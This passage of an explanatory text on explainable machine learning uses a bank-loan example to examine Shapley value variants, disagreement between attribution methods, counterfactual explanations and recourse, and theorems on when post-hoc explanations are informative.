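Averaging over a group can also hide large effects that cancel out. In the bicycle example, time of day had an average share of only 3 rentals but the largest share of any feature in over 60% of individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others.

### When features go together

People with steady incomes are more likely to have savings, so the bank must decide what to assume about savings when only income is known. An *interventional* value function draws savings values from the whole population, regardless of income. A *conditional* value function draws them only from people whose income is like the applicant's. The two give the same shares if the features are independent.

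*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a small example to argue for the interventional version. In lending terms, a bank approves everyone with a clean record and ignores savings. Half its applicants have clean records, and they are exactly the ones with savings. The average output is 1/2, and the output for a woman with a missed payment and no savings is 0.

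Under the interventional version, her missed payment has a share of −1/2 and her lack of savings has a share of 0. Under the conditional version, her lack of savings implies that she missed a payment, so it also lowers the expected output to 0. Whichever fact is considered first is assigned the whole −1/2. Averaging over the two orders gives each fact −1/4, so half of the attribution goes to her savings, which the bank never uses.

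Conditional shares could hide discrimination. Merrick and Taly imagine a removals firm whose model hires men and rejects women, regardless of whether they can lift. All the good lifters among the applicants are men. For a man who lifts well, the conditional shares are 0.05 for being male and 0.05 for lifting, so the model appears to weigh lifting as much as sex. The interventional shares are 0.10 for being male and 0 for lifting.

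Supporters of conditional values reply that the interventional version tests the model on people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. The training data contained no such people, so the model's outputs for them may be meaningless. Conditional values can also reveal discrimination that interventional values don't. If a bank removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcodes that are closely related to it, the interventional share for ethnicity is 0, but the conditional share can be large.

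Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose, and they give an experiment for each side. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by their shares, and set the features to the population average one by one in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's interventional share is the change that results from setting it to its average. In the second, they made up a response to a cancer drug that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and conditional values found more of the 40. That suits a biologist, who wants to know about all the genes connected with the response, even if the model uses only some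 of them.

An applicant who asks why a bank refused her is asking about the bank's model, so interventional values suit her better. They are also easier to calculate. Conditional values require an estimate of how the features vary together, and a crude estimate can ruin the result. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if none of the applicant's exact values occurs elsewhere in the data, as can easily happen with incomes recorded to the penny, the simplest method gives every feature an equal share, even features that the model ignores.

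"SHAP value" can mean either a conditional or an interventional value, so readers have to check which kind a document uses. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but approximated them by assuming that features are independent, which in effect gives interventional values. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and the definition wrong. Sarpong and Commey report that Kernel SHAP uses interventional values by default, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard.

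Neither kind represents one feature causing another. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third kind that does, and it separates a feature's direct effect on the output from its effect through other features. If losing a job led to the missed payment, the job loss could then receive credit for its direct effect and for its effect through the missed payment. As with LEWIS, someone has to supply the causal knowledge first.

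### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

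The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and three other gradient methods. They used eight models and four datasets, including 4,937 defendants with COMPAS scores and 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the German loans, which have twenty features. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, the rank correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the correlation between integrated gradients and one of the other gradient methods was 0.001.

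Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient, for example, agreed well with a smoothed version of itself but poorly with integrated gradients, which multiplies the slope by how far the feature is from the baseline. For the refused loan applicant, the plain gradient is zero for every feature, while integrated gradients assigns −2/3 to the missed payment. Random sampling can't account for much of the disagreement, because the researchers used large enough samples for the results to settle and calculated the Shapley values for COMPAS exactly.

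In the last part of the study, 25 people chose between conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They often preferred the method with the better theory or the more recent paper, or the explanation that matched their intuition. Of the fourteen who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring which explanation matched the model better. The paper's figure of 86% for people with no principled approach therefore represents only twelve of these fourteen people.

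Other work suggests that the choice of method can change what an analyst believes about a model. Mothilal and colleagues examined a model that predicted hospital admissions from over 200 features. LIME gave the most importance to patients' main complaints, while SHAP gave the most to demographic features.

More recent research has focused on how accurate the methods are and why they disagree, more than on how often they disagree. Selbæk and Hammer's comparison showed that some methods capture a model's outputs much better than others. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found that a relevant feature can become irrelevant under a different baseline. For example, savings become irrelevant when the applicant compares herself with her sister.

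*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that different explanation methods give similar results. This would confuse analysts less, but two methods can give similar results and both be misleading. Sarpong and Commey prefer to make the differences visible with a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. Readers can then see that two reports with different baselines don't contradict each other.

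A checklist helps less if one side wants a particular answer. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, note that the bank and a refused applicant have opposing interests, and that the bank usually chooses the method. If the bank doesn't want to discuss how it treats people without savings, it can compare her with approved applicants who also have no savings, and the share for savings will be exactly 0. Every number in the letter would be correct, and she couldn't detect the choice from them, since even a complete set of shares may reveal little about how a complex model behaves.

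### Can an irrelevant feature come top?

Huang and Marques-Silva argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that Shapley values can be misleading even when calculated exactly. They call a feature relevant to an outcome if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. A feature can be irrelevant to one person's outcome even though the model uses it for other people.

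The applicant in case 7 of the loan table has a missed payment, no income and some savings. The missed payment alone is enough for her to be refused, whatever her income and savings. With the whole population as the baseline, her Shapley values are −10/24 for the missed payment, −1/24 for the lack of income and +2/24 for the savings. A list of every feature with a negative value would therefore include her lack of income, even though it is irrelevant to her refusal.

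An irrelevant feature can even have the largest value. *Explainability is NOT a Game* gives an example using a decision tree with four features, and a small extension of the bank's rule gives another. Suppose the bank lends to people with a clean record who also have an income, savings or a guarantor. It refuses a woman who has a clean record but none of the three. Her clean record has the largest value, although it played no part in the refusal.

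If each feature is again present half the time, the average output is 7/16. Her clean payment record is equally likely to be revealed first, second, third or last, which raises the expected output by 7/16, 6/16, 4/16 or 0 respectively, an average of 17/64. The other three features get −15/64 each, so ranking the features by size, ignoring sign, puts her payment record first. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no rules with any number of features, but leaves open how common such rules are.

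One possible reply is that the sign matters. The clean record has a positive value, so it counted in her favour, and a bank that lists only negative values would leave it out. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects this reply, arguing that an irrelevant feature plays no role in producing or changing the outcome. That claim seems too strong in this woman's case, because a guarantor would get her the loan only if her record stayed clean. Even so, the sign doesn't solve the problem in case 7, where the lack of income is irrelevant but has a negative value.

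Changing the baseline also helps with the woman's case but not with case 7. Everyone the bank approves has a clean record, so comparing the woman with approved applicants gives her record a share of 0 and the other three features −1/3 each. For case 7, the same kind of comparison still gives the lack of income −1/9, because one approved applicant has an income but no savings and would lose the loan without the income.

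Shapley values account for the difference between an output and a baseline, and a feature can affect that difference without helping to determine the outcome. An applicant told that a feature "contributed to the refusal" is unlikely to make this distinction. If the model is simple enough, the bank can also calculate the minimal sufficient sets and leave out of its letter any feature that belongs to none of them.

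## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar application that would have had a different outcome, so the refused applicant can see what she would have to change to get the loan. Shapley values don't give her this information.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations of automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells a customer that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. This explanation doesn't require her to understand the model or the bank to disclose it. Wachter and her colleagues hoped such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. In 2025, the European Union's Court of Justice hinted at something similar.

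### Searching for the closest approval

Training adjusts a model's parameters, but Wachter and colleagues keep these fixed and adjust the application instead. For an application *x*, they look for the altered version *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over λ, of λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

*f* is the model, *y*′ is the score the applicant needs, and *d* measures the distance between the two applications. The first term penalizes missing the score, and the second penalizes changing the application. In practice, a program starts with a small λ, finds the best *x*′, and repeats with a larger λ until the score is close enough to *y*′.

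Suppose the score is the applicant's income divided by £100,000, the threshold is 0.45, and every £10,000 counts as one unit of distance. For someone who earns £30,000, the best *x*′ is an income of £40,000 when λ is 100, £44,500 when λ is 1,000 and £44,950 when λ is 10,000. As λ grows, *x*′ approaches £45,000, the smallest income that gets the loan.

With a complicated model, the program may stop at an application that is only the best among its immediate neighbours. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the closest result.

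### What counts as close

Before a program can find the closest application, someone has to decide how a change in income compares with a change in, say, years of employment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much the feature typically varies between people, and adding up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ.

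If five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £100,000, the median is £30,000. The distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £70,000, and their median is £10,000, so a rise of £15,000 counts as a change of 1.5. The high earner has little effect on the scale. Adding up absolute changes tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features, whereas adding up squared changes favours small alterations to many.

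The choice of distance can change the answer completely. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. They then asked what would have to be different for each student to get an average prediction. For one white student with an above-average prediction, three distances gave these answers:

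| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (actual values) | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared changes, not rescaled | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared changes, divided by the standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute changes, divided by the MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

All three answers are about the same network and student, but nobody can have a grade average of −1.6. The program also produced values such as 0.9 and −0.3 for race, which the data record as either 0 or 1, until the researchers restricted it to those two values. It then changed the race of both black students in the examples to white, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many ways to change the outcome.

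In the loan table, half of all applicants have each feature, so every MAD is 1/2 and changing any feature adds 2 to the distance. The refused woman's two nearest approvals, a clean record with an income (case 2) or with savings (case 3), are both at a distance of 4, and the method ranks neither above the other. If the bank's letter mentions only one, whoever wrote the letter or the software chose which.

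A different mix of customers could break the tie. If only one applicant in ten had savings, their standard deviation would be 0.3, compared with 0.5 for income. Dividing by the standard deviation would make gaining savings count as 3.3 and gaining an income as 2, so the bank would tell her to find an income. That advice would not depend on whether she would find it easier to save or to get a job. Dividing by the MAD wouldn't work because the MAD for savings would be 0, so the bank would have to choose a scale by hand.

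### Plausible, actionable and diverse

Researchers want a counterfactual to be plausible as well as close to the original. In image recognition, programs that look for the smallest change that alters a photograph's label often find one that people can barely see. The altered photograph isn't the kind of image a camera would produce, so it explains little. Restricting the search to regions where the training data contain many real cases can make counterfactuals more plausible.

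A plausible application may require changes that the applicant can't make. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) distinguishes what is plausible from what is possible to do. For example, a 50-year-old applicant is plausible, but a 30-year-old can't become one by next month. Berk Ustun and colleagues addressed this by replacing the distance with a measure of how hard the changes are to make, and by ruling out changes to features such as age and race. Their aim was recourse, meaning steps a person can take to get a better outcome next time. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds constraints that differ from person to person, and a short set of prompts to identify them.

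If such changes are ruled out, the bank's advice may mention only what an applicant can change, even when her age or race was decisive. She could then wrongly conclude that she had control over the outcome. There may also be no permitted change that gets her the loan.

If the bank gives the refused woman several counterfactuals, she is more likely to get one she can use. Wachter and colleagues suggest using the different counterfactuals their program finds when it starts from different points. The bank could tell her about case 2 and case 3 and let her decide which is more realistic.

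### Four hidden assumptions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that such advice is useful only if certain easily overlooked assumptions hold. They make the same criticism of the lists of main reasons that American lenders give rejected applicants.

Counterfactual advice assumes that each change to a feature corresponds to an action. "Earn $5,000 more" could mean asking for a raise, working more hours or finding a better-paid job. If the lender also considers length of employment, a new job resets it, and the lender may refuse the applicant again even though she now earns enough. If she waits for a raise instead, both features improve, and she may need less extra income than the lender said. Advice to clear a missed payment is similarly vague, since it might mean paying what she owes, waiting until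 the entry leaves her record, or proving that it was a mistake.

It also assumes that features share a common scale. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, while a competitor's data might make it $10,000. If an applicant could qualify with either $8,000 more income or one more year in her job, the first lender would advise her to wait a year and the second to earn more, though her situation is the same. She cares about the effort, time or money each change would take, which varies from person to person.

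Another assumption is that the features matter only to this decision. A loan applicant who is about to change jobs for better health insurance could get the loan by following advice to stay in her current job, but she would miss out on the better insurance. She may also hurt her chances of getting the loan by changing something the lender didn't mention. If the lender tells her only to earn more and reduce her debts, she could move to a better-paid job without knowing that length of employment counts. The lender could prevent this by also telling her what has to stay the same.

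Finally, the advice assumes that the model is stable, monotonic and binary. Lenders retrain their models, perhaps because of a recession or because borrowers have followed earlier advice, so an applicant who makes the suggested changes may be assessed by a different model. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if the model has changed.

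A model is monotonic in a feature if moving that feature in the recommended direction never hurts. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have spent five or more. An applicant who waits too long would be worse off. Lenders also set interest rates, so the outcome may not be a simple yes or no. Someone who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may never find out that other changes would have got her a cheaper one.

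### Who chooses the explanation

The company that makes the decision usually settles all these questions. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could explain how to qualify for whichever interest rate earns it the most. In the loan example, a bank that wants more deposits could tell the refused woman to clear her missed payment and build savings, without mentioning that she could qualify with an income instead of savings. The letter would be true, and she would have no reason to suspect she had another option.

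Even a well-meaning lender doesn't know enough about her to choose well. It could ask about her health, family and plans, but this would intrude on her privacy in order to respect her choices, which Barocas and colleagues call an autonomy paradox. People tell their lawyers such things, but lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests and lenders generally don't. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for companies that explain their decisions. At a minimum, they would make companies disclose how they generate explanations. They also recommend studying what successful applicants in similar circumstances actually did.

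The bank could leave the choice to the applicant by giving her many counterfactuals, or a tool that shows how her result would change if she altered her details. Credit Karma, a consumer finance company, offers a tool like this for credit scores. But people can reconstruct a model if they get enough answers from it, so companies that want to keep their models secret will probably limit how many they give.

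With the bank's small rule, this happens almost at once. Nine sensible rules fit a letter that lists her three problems. If the bank adds that the closest approval requires a clean record and an income, three rules remain. If it also says that a clean record and savings would be equally good, two remain, and they differ only on applicants who have a missed payment, an income and savings. If it then says that no other pair of changes would be enough, only the real rule is left, and she has a full reason. A model with hundreds of features would take far more questions, but giving her more freedom to explore her options would still leave the bank less able to keep its model secret.

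### When one change leads to another

Wachter and colleagues hold every other feature constant when they change one. This makes sense for checking the bank's records, because an error in someone's recorded income doesn't alter their savings. They also doubt that companies could build accurate causal models and explain them to customers. But when people act on advice, changing one feature often changes others.

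Karimi and colleagues give the example of a person with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender requires the salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000, and hers comes to $200,000. By the usual method, she would need to raise her salary to $100,000 or her balance to $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to her balance. Her total then rises by $10,000 + 5 × $3,000 = $25,000, so she needs a raise of only $10,000 rather than $25,000.

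The recommended change can also be too small. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that looks at the difference between income and spending. Suppose it requires a difference of £1,000 a month and an applicant has £500. If her spending stays the same, another £500 of income is enough. If she spends half of any extra income, she needs another £1,000, and if she spends all of it, no raise will be enough.

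Karimi and colleagues therefore look for the set of actions that takes the least effort instead of the closest application, and use a causal model to work out how each action would affect the other features. They prove that making the changes in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the application it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others. For the refused woman, causal knowledge could settle the tie. A steady income would let her pay what she owes and start saving, both of which she would otherwise struggle to do, so the best advice would be to look for work first. But the bank can't learn this from its model.

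It may not be able to learn this from data about its customers either. Plečko and colleagues construct two causal models that can't be told apart using ordinary data. They can be read as models of a training course. People score 0 on average without the course and 1 with it, and the pass mark is 1. In the first model, the course adds exactly one point to everyone's score. In the second, anyone above average without the course would be equally far below average with it, and vice versa. A woman who scores 0.5 without the course would get 1.5 with it in the first model and 0.5 in the second. Both models predict the same spread of scores in each group, so even a randomised experiment couldn't show whether the course would help her.

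Records of the same people before and after a change can help, but people's circumstances also shift between attempts. In another example, a student scores 0 in an exam with a pass mark of 1, and attending office hours would add one point. She would pass the second time if everything else stayed the same, but she may sleep worse or be under more stress, and in the researchers' model her chance of passing is only one half. A bank should therefore usually present such advice as improving an applicant's chances, unless it has promised to accept applicants who follow it.

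Applicants can also change their score without becoming any more likely to repay, for example by opening credit card accounts they don't need. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study what happens when many people do this. The score becomes a worse predictor, the lender retrains its model, and the old advice stops working. They look for a stable model, one that retraining would reproduce after people respond to the advice. They prove that repeated retraining gets close to such a model if people don't respond too strongly. In tests on credit data, taking causal effects into account reduced the incentive to game the score. The proof requires a linear scoring rule and a known causal diagram, and a real lender may have neither.

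### How hard the closest case is to find

Even without causal effects, finding the closest counterfactual can take too long. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews the proven results for different models. Fast algorithms exist for single decision trees and monotonic models, but the problem is NP-hard for common neural networks and large collections of trees. Even for monotonic models, where finding one counterfactual is easy, listing all of them can be hard, which limits how many options a bank can promise to give.

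Artelt and colleagues also prove that even approximate answers are hard to guarantee. When the two terms in the sum that Wachter and colleagues minimise have a fixed balance, no fast algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of 2ⁿ of the best possible, where *n* is the size of the model, or even within 2 to the power of any polynomial in *n*. This applies to neural networks with a single hidden layer, collections of decision trees and models that base their output on the most similar past cases. If the distance is the number of changed features, the distance can't grow nearly that fast, so an error this large must come from missing the required score. A fast algorithm may therefore fail to find an approval even where one exists.

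The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists believe. It covers the worst case for models with yes-or-no features, so the problem may be much easier for a given bank's model. With 30 such features, there are only 4,525 ways to change up to three of them, and a bank can try them all in moments. The problem becomes hard when no small change is enough or there are very many features. Much less is known about features that vary continuously, such as income, and Artelt and colleagues found no results for causal counterfactuals. They suggest accepting a reasonably good answer in many applications and using simpler models where people need the best one.

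### Three promises a bank can't always keep

Some limits on counterfactual explanations would remain even with a faster computer. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) lists nine properties that one might want from a method and proves that seven combinations of them are impossible. The results hold for any classifier whose features each have a finite number of possible values.

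One set of reasonable-sounding promises is impossible to keep together: the bank always gives an explanation, the explanation mentions only things the applicant doesn't yet have, and those things would be enough to get anyone the loan. The applicant in case 4, for example, has a clean record but no income and no savings. An income would get her the loan, but it isn't enough for everyone, because the bank refuses people who have an income and a missed payment (case 6). Savings aren't enough for everyone either, nor are both together (case 5).

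Amgoud and Cooper show that their properties separate five types of counterfactual, and that nearly all existing methods produce the same type. This type gives new feature values that would change one person's outcome if everything else about her stayed the same, but the same changes aren't guaranteed to work for anyone else. Another type names facts that everyone with a given outcome shares. For example, every approved loan applicant has a clean record, but refusals have no explanation of this type because the refused applicants have no single feature value in common. Amgoud and Cooper think explanations that name the existing facts behind an outcome suit people better, because one fact can stand for a range of alternatives, but they didn't test this on people.

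The bank could tell the applicant in case 4, "You would get the loan with an income," which is true of her today. If it also mentions her clean record, it can give a guarantee that holds for every applicant: "Anyone with a clean record and an income gets the loan." She would then also know not to miss a payment while she looks for work.

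## When a key-factor explanation is informative

Suppose the bank writes to the refused applicant, "We turned you down because your score was below our threshold." The letter is true and matches what the model computes, but she could have inferred as much from the refusal alone. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) test whether an explanation adds anything by asking which of the bank's possible models she can rule out after reading it.

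They start with the set of all functions that the model could be, given what she already knows about it. Her outcome lets her discard every function that would have given her a different one, and the explanation then lets her discard every remaining function for which it would be wrong. If the explanation rules out no further functions, it is trivial. The letter about the threshold is trivial, as is any letter the bank makes up without consulting the model.

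### Counting the rules that remain

With three yes-or-no features, the applicant can count the possible rules. There are 256, and half of them refuse her case (case 8), so her refusal leaves 128. Suppose the bank adds that the closest approved application, measured by the number of features that differ from hers, has a clean record and a steady income but no savings (case 2).

| What she knows | Cases settled | Rules left |
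|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 256 |
| The bank refused her | 8 | 128 |
| It would approve case 2 | 8, 2 | 64 |
| It would approve nothing closer | 8, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 8 |

Most of the reduction comes from the word "closest". Cases 4, 6 and 7 each differ from hers in one feature, so the bank must refuse all three. Only cases 1, 3 and 5 are still open, which leaves 2³ = 8 possible rules. One of these is the bank's real rule. Others are odd, such as a rule that approves case 2 but refuses the same person once she has savings (case 1).

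Counting no longer works when there are infinitely many possible functions, as there are for a model that uses exact incomes. Günther and colleagues therefore compare sets of functions by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can match random labels:

1. Draw *n* applicants at random.
2. Toss a coin for each one and label them +1 or −1.
3. Find the function in the set that matches the labels best, scoring each applicant by the label multiplied by the function's output.
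4. Average the best score over many draws and tosses.

In symbols, the complexity of a set *G* is

*R*ₙ(*G*) = E [ sup over *g* in *G* of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ *g*(*x*ᵢ) ],

where σᵢ is the label of applicant *x*ᵢ. If a set contains functions of every shape, one of them will match almost any labels, and the complexity is high. If it contains only one function, the complexity is 0, because coin tosses agree with that function as often as they disagree. An explanation is informative if the functions that fit both the outcome and the explanation have a lower complexity than the functions that fit the outcome alone.

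For the loan table, one can work this out by hand with *n* = 1, counting an approval as +1 and a refusal as −1. If the drawn applicant's case is still open, some remaining rule matches the label however the coin lands, so the best score is 1. If the case is settled, all the remaining rules give the same output, which scores 0 on average. With all eight cases equally common, the complexity is the share of cases still open. It is 7/8 after the refusal, 6/8 once she knows that the bank would approve case 2, and 3/8 once she also knows that no closer case would be approved, so both statements about case 2 are informative.

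An explanation can also rule out some functions without lowering the complexity. The score from a decision tree is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero for practically everyone. If the bank tells the applicant that her gradient is zero, she can rule out only the trees that jump exactly at her values. The remaining trees can still produce almost any pattern of scores.

### Features that can take any value

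In the table, one applicant in eight is case 2, so settling that case matters. Suppose instead that the model uses exact amounts, and the bank tells her that it would approve her with an income of £31,250 and savings of £4,100. If all she knows about the model is that its score varies continuously, she has learned the outcome at a single point, and the chance that a randomly drawn applicant is at exactly that point is zero. We can add a narrow spike to any function that matches the random labels well, so that it also approves this application, without changing its output for any of the people drawn. The complexity therefore stays the same, so the explanation isn't informative. Real incomes come in whole pence, so she does gain something, but far less than she did from the table.

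The guarantee that no approval is closer doesn't lose its value in this way, because it means the bank would refuse every application within a certain distance of hers, and some randomly drawn applicants will fall within that distance. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual with this guarantee "strong" and prove that it is informative even if the model could be any continuous function. But most software searches near the applicant and returns an approval it happens to find, which is only a "weak" counterfactual. Finding the closest approval can take too long if the model is complex.

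Gradients have the same problem as weak counterfactuals, because the slope can change immediately on either side of the applicant. Günther and colleagues consider functions that stay very close to a straight line but have tiny, steep ripples. The slope at any point depends on the ripple there and doesn't indicate the line's direction.

Knowing the applicant's interventional Shapley values doesn't reduce the set's ability to match random labels at all, even though these values average over the whole population. A program computes them by mixing her feature values with other people's. Apart from the overall average, it uses the model's outputs only for people who share at least one of her exact feature values. Randomly drawn applicants almost certainly share none, so a sufficiently deep decision tree can put each of them in a separate box with whatever label the coin gave them. The tree can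 then set its outputs for the mixed cases so that her Shapley values match those the bank reported. It can also match the overall average, because the boxes can be small enough to hardly affect it.

The table below gives the main results. An anchor is a rule such as "income under £20,000 and savings under £1,000", together with the share of people fitting the rule who get the same outcome as the applicant. An anchor with no exceptions resembles a sufficient set that covers a range of values.

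| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | linear, or a function whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
| Shapley values | any decision tree | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | any decision tree | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Weak counterfactual | any decision tree or continuous function | a tree of limited depth, or a function of limited slope if the bank also gives the new score |

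Anchors without exceptions are informative for decision trees of any depth, and strong counterfactuals are informative for both these trees and all continuous functions. The title of the 2025 paper is therefore stronger than its theorems justify. An explanation can be informative about a very complicated model if it establishes the outcome for a whole region rather than one point.

The result for Shapley values applies even to models that add up a separate curve for each feature, if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged. In such a model, each feature's share is exactly the height of its curve at the applicant's value, measured from the curve's average. But if the curve can jump anywhere, knowing its height at an income of £21,340 does not help predict its height at £21,350.

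It also would not help if many customers compared their letters. Günther and colleagues note that explanations that are each uninformative remain uninformative together, however many there are.

### How much the background knowledge matters

These results depend on what the applicant knew beforehand, and few applicants would think that a bank's model could be any continuous function. If the bank arranged the features so that higher is better and promised that a higher value never hurts on any of them, even a weak counterfactual would show that everyone who scores at least as high as the approved application on every feature would also get the loan. A promise about savings alone wouldn't be enough, as Günther and colleagues prove in their later work on explanation cards. It would cover only people who match the approved application exactly in everything except savings, and a random applicant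 almost never does.

The definition also doesn't measure how much an explanation adds. Suppose the applicant knows a limit on how fast the slope of the score can change. Her gradient is then informative however high the limit is, but if the limit is very high, she learns something only about people almost identical to herself. Günther and colleagues leave open how to measure this, and they treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. An informative explanation can still be unreadable or irrelevant to what the applicant wanted to know.

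Günther and colleagues argue that it is fair to ask what a local explanation reveals about other decisions, even though it is only supposed to account for one. Their reason is that the methods produce the explanation by examining the model's outputs for other inputs. The applicant also has a reason to care about other inputs, since her details will be different when she applies again.

### Would a higher income help?

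A person often wants the answer to one particular question, such as whether earning more would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular attribution methods can't reliably answer it. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if a feature's share depends only on its own function when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature.

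The problem arises even with one feature. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, and an applicant scores 0.30 when the average score is 0.50. Completeness requires that her income get a share of −0.20. But the score could be rising, falling or flat around her income, because any of these curves can pass through 0.30 there and average 0.50. She can conclude from the negative share that she scores below average, but not that more income would raise her score.

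Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features under two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range she is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, a model can combine any behaviour near the applicant with any share for the feature. Two models can therefore give her the same attribution even though more income would raise her score under one and lower it under the other.

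Suppose she uses the attribution to decide whether more income helps or hurts. Let *p* be her lowest chance of being right across all the models where it helps, and *q* her lowest chance across all those where it hurts. The theorem is that *p* + *q* ≤ 1. She would get a sum of exactly 1 by tossing a coin instead.

This guarantee covers the worst case, and explanations of a bank's actual model may be much more reliable. The assumptions also exclude the bank's three-feature rule, whose features have only two values each. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that errors can be common even among very simple models. For example, a model might be the curve *ax*² − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. If *x* averages 0 in the baseline and *x*² averages 0.6, then at *x* = 1 the share is 0.4*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. These have opposite signs when *a* is between 0.5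 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

They also tested neural networks trained on eight standard table and image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 test cases. In each case, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and compared the change in the output with the change expected from the feature's attribution. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying features the output was sensitive to. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

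Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always identifies whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. This is compatible with the finding that gradients aren't informative about differentiable functions in general. The gradient is accurate within some range around the applicant, but she doesn't know how wide that range is, and it may be too narrow to include anyone else.

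People do draw the conclusions that the theorem shows are unjustified. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. A criterion with a Shapley value of zero can still affect the estimate, because the effects of setting it to different values may cancel out.

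They recommend choosing the question first and then running the model to answer it. To find out whether more income would help the applicant, the bank can run her application with twenty different incomes and compare the scores. This takes twenty evaluations and no theory of attribution, though it covers only the incomes the bank tries.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for some extremely simple functions when features are correlated. It also gives a positive result for attributions that score groups of features. For the refused applicant, a group score could show that her lack of income and lack of savings counted against her together, which two separate scores can't show.

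### When the bank and the applicant want different things

An applicant usually can't run her own tests, so she depends on what the bank chooses to tell her. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts, such as a developer looking for faults in a model, from adversarial ones, such as a customer disputing a refusal. A developer who gets several different explanations of the same output may find something to check in each of them, but a bank that expects a complaint can pick the one that is hardest to dispute.

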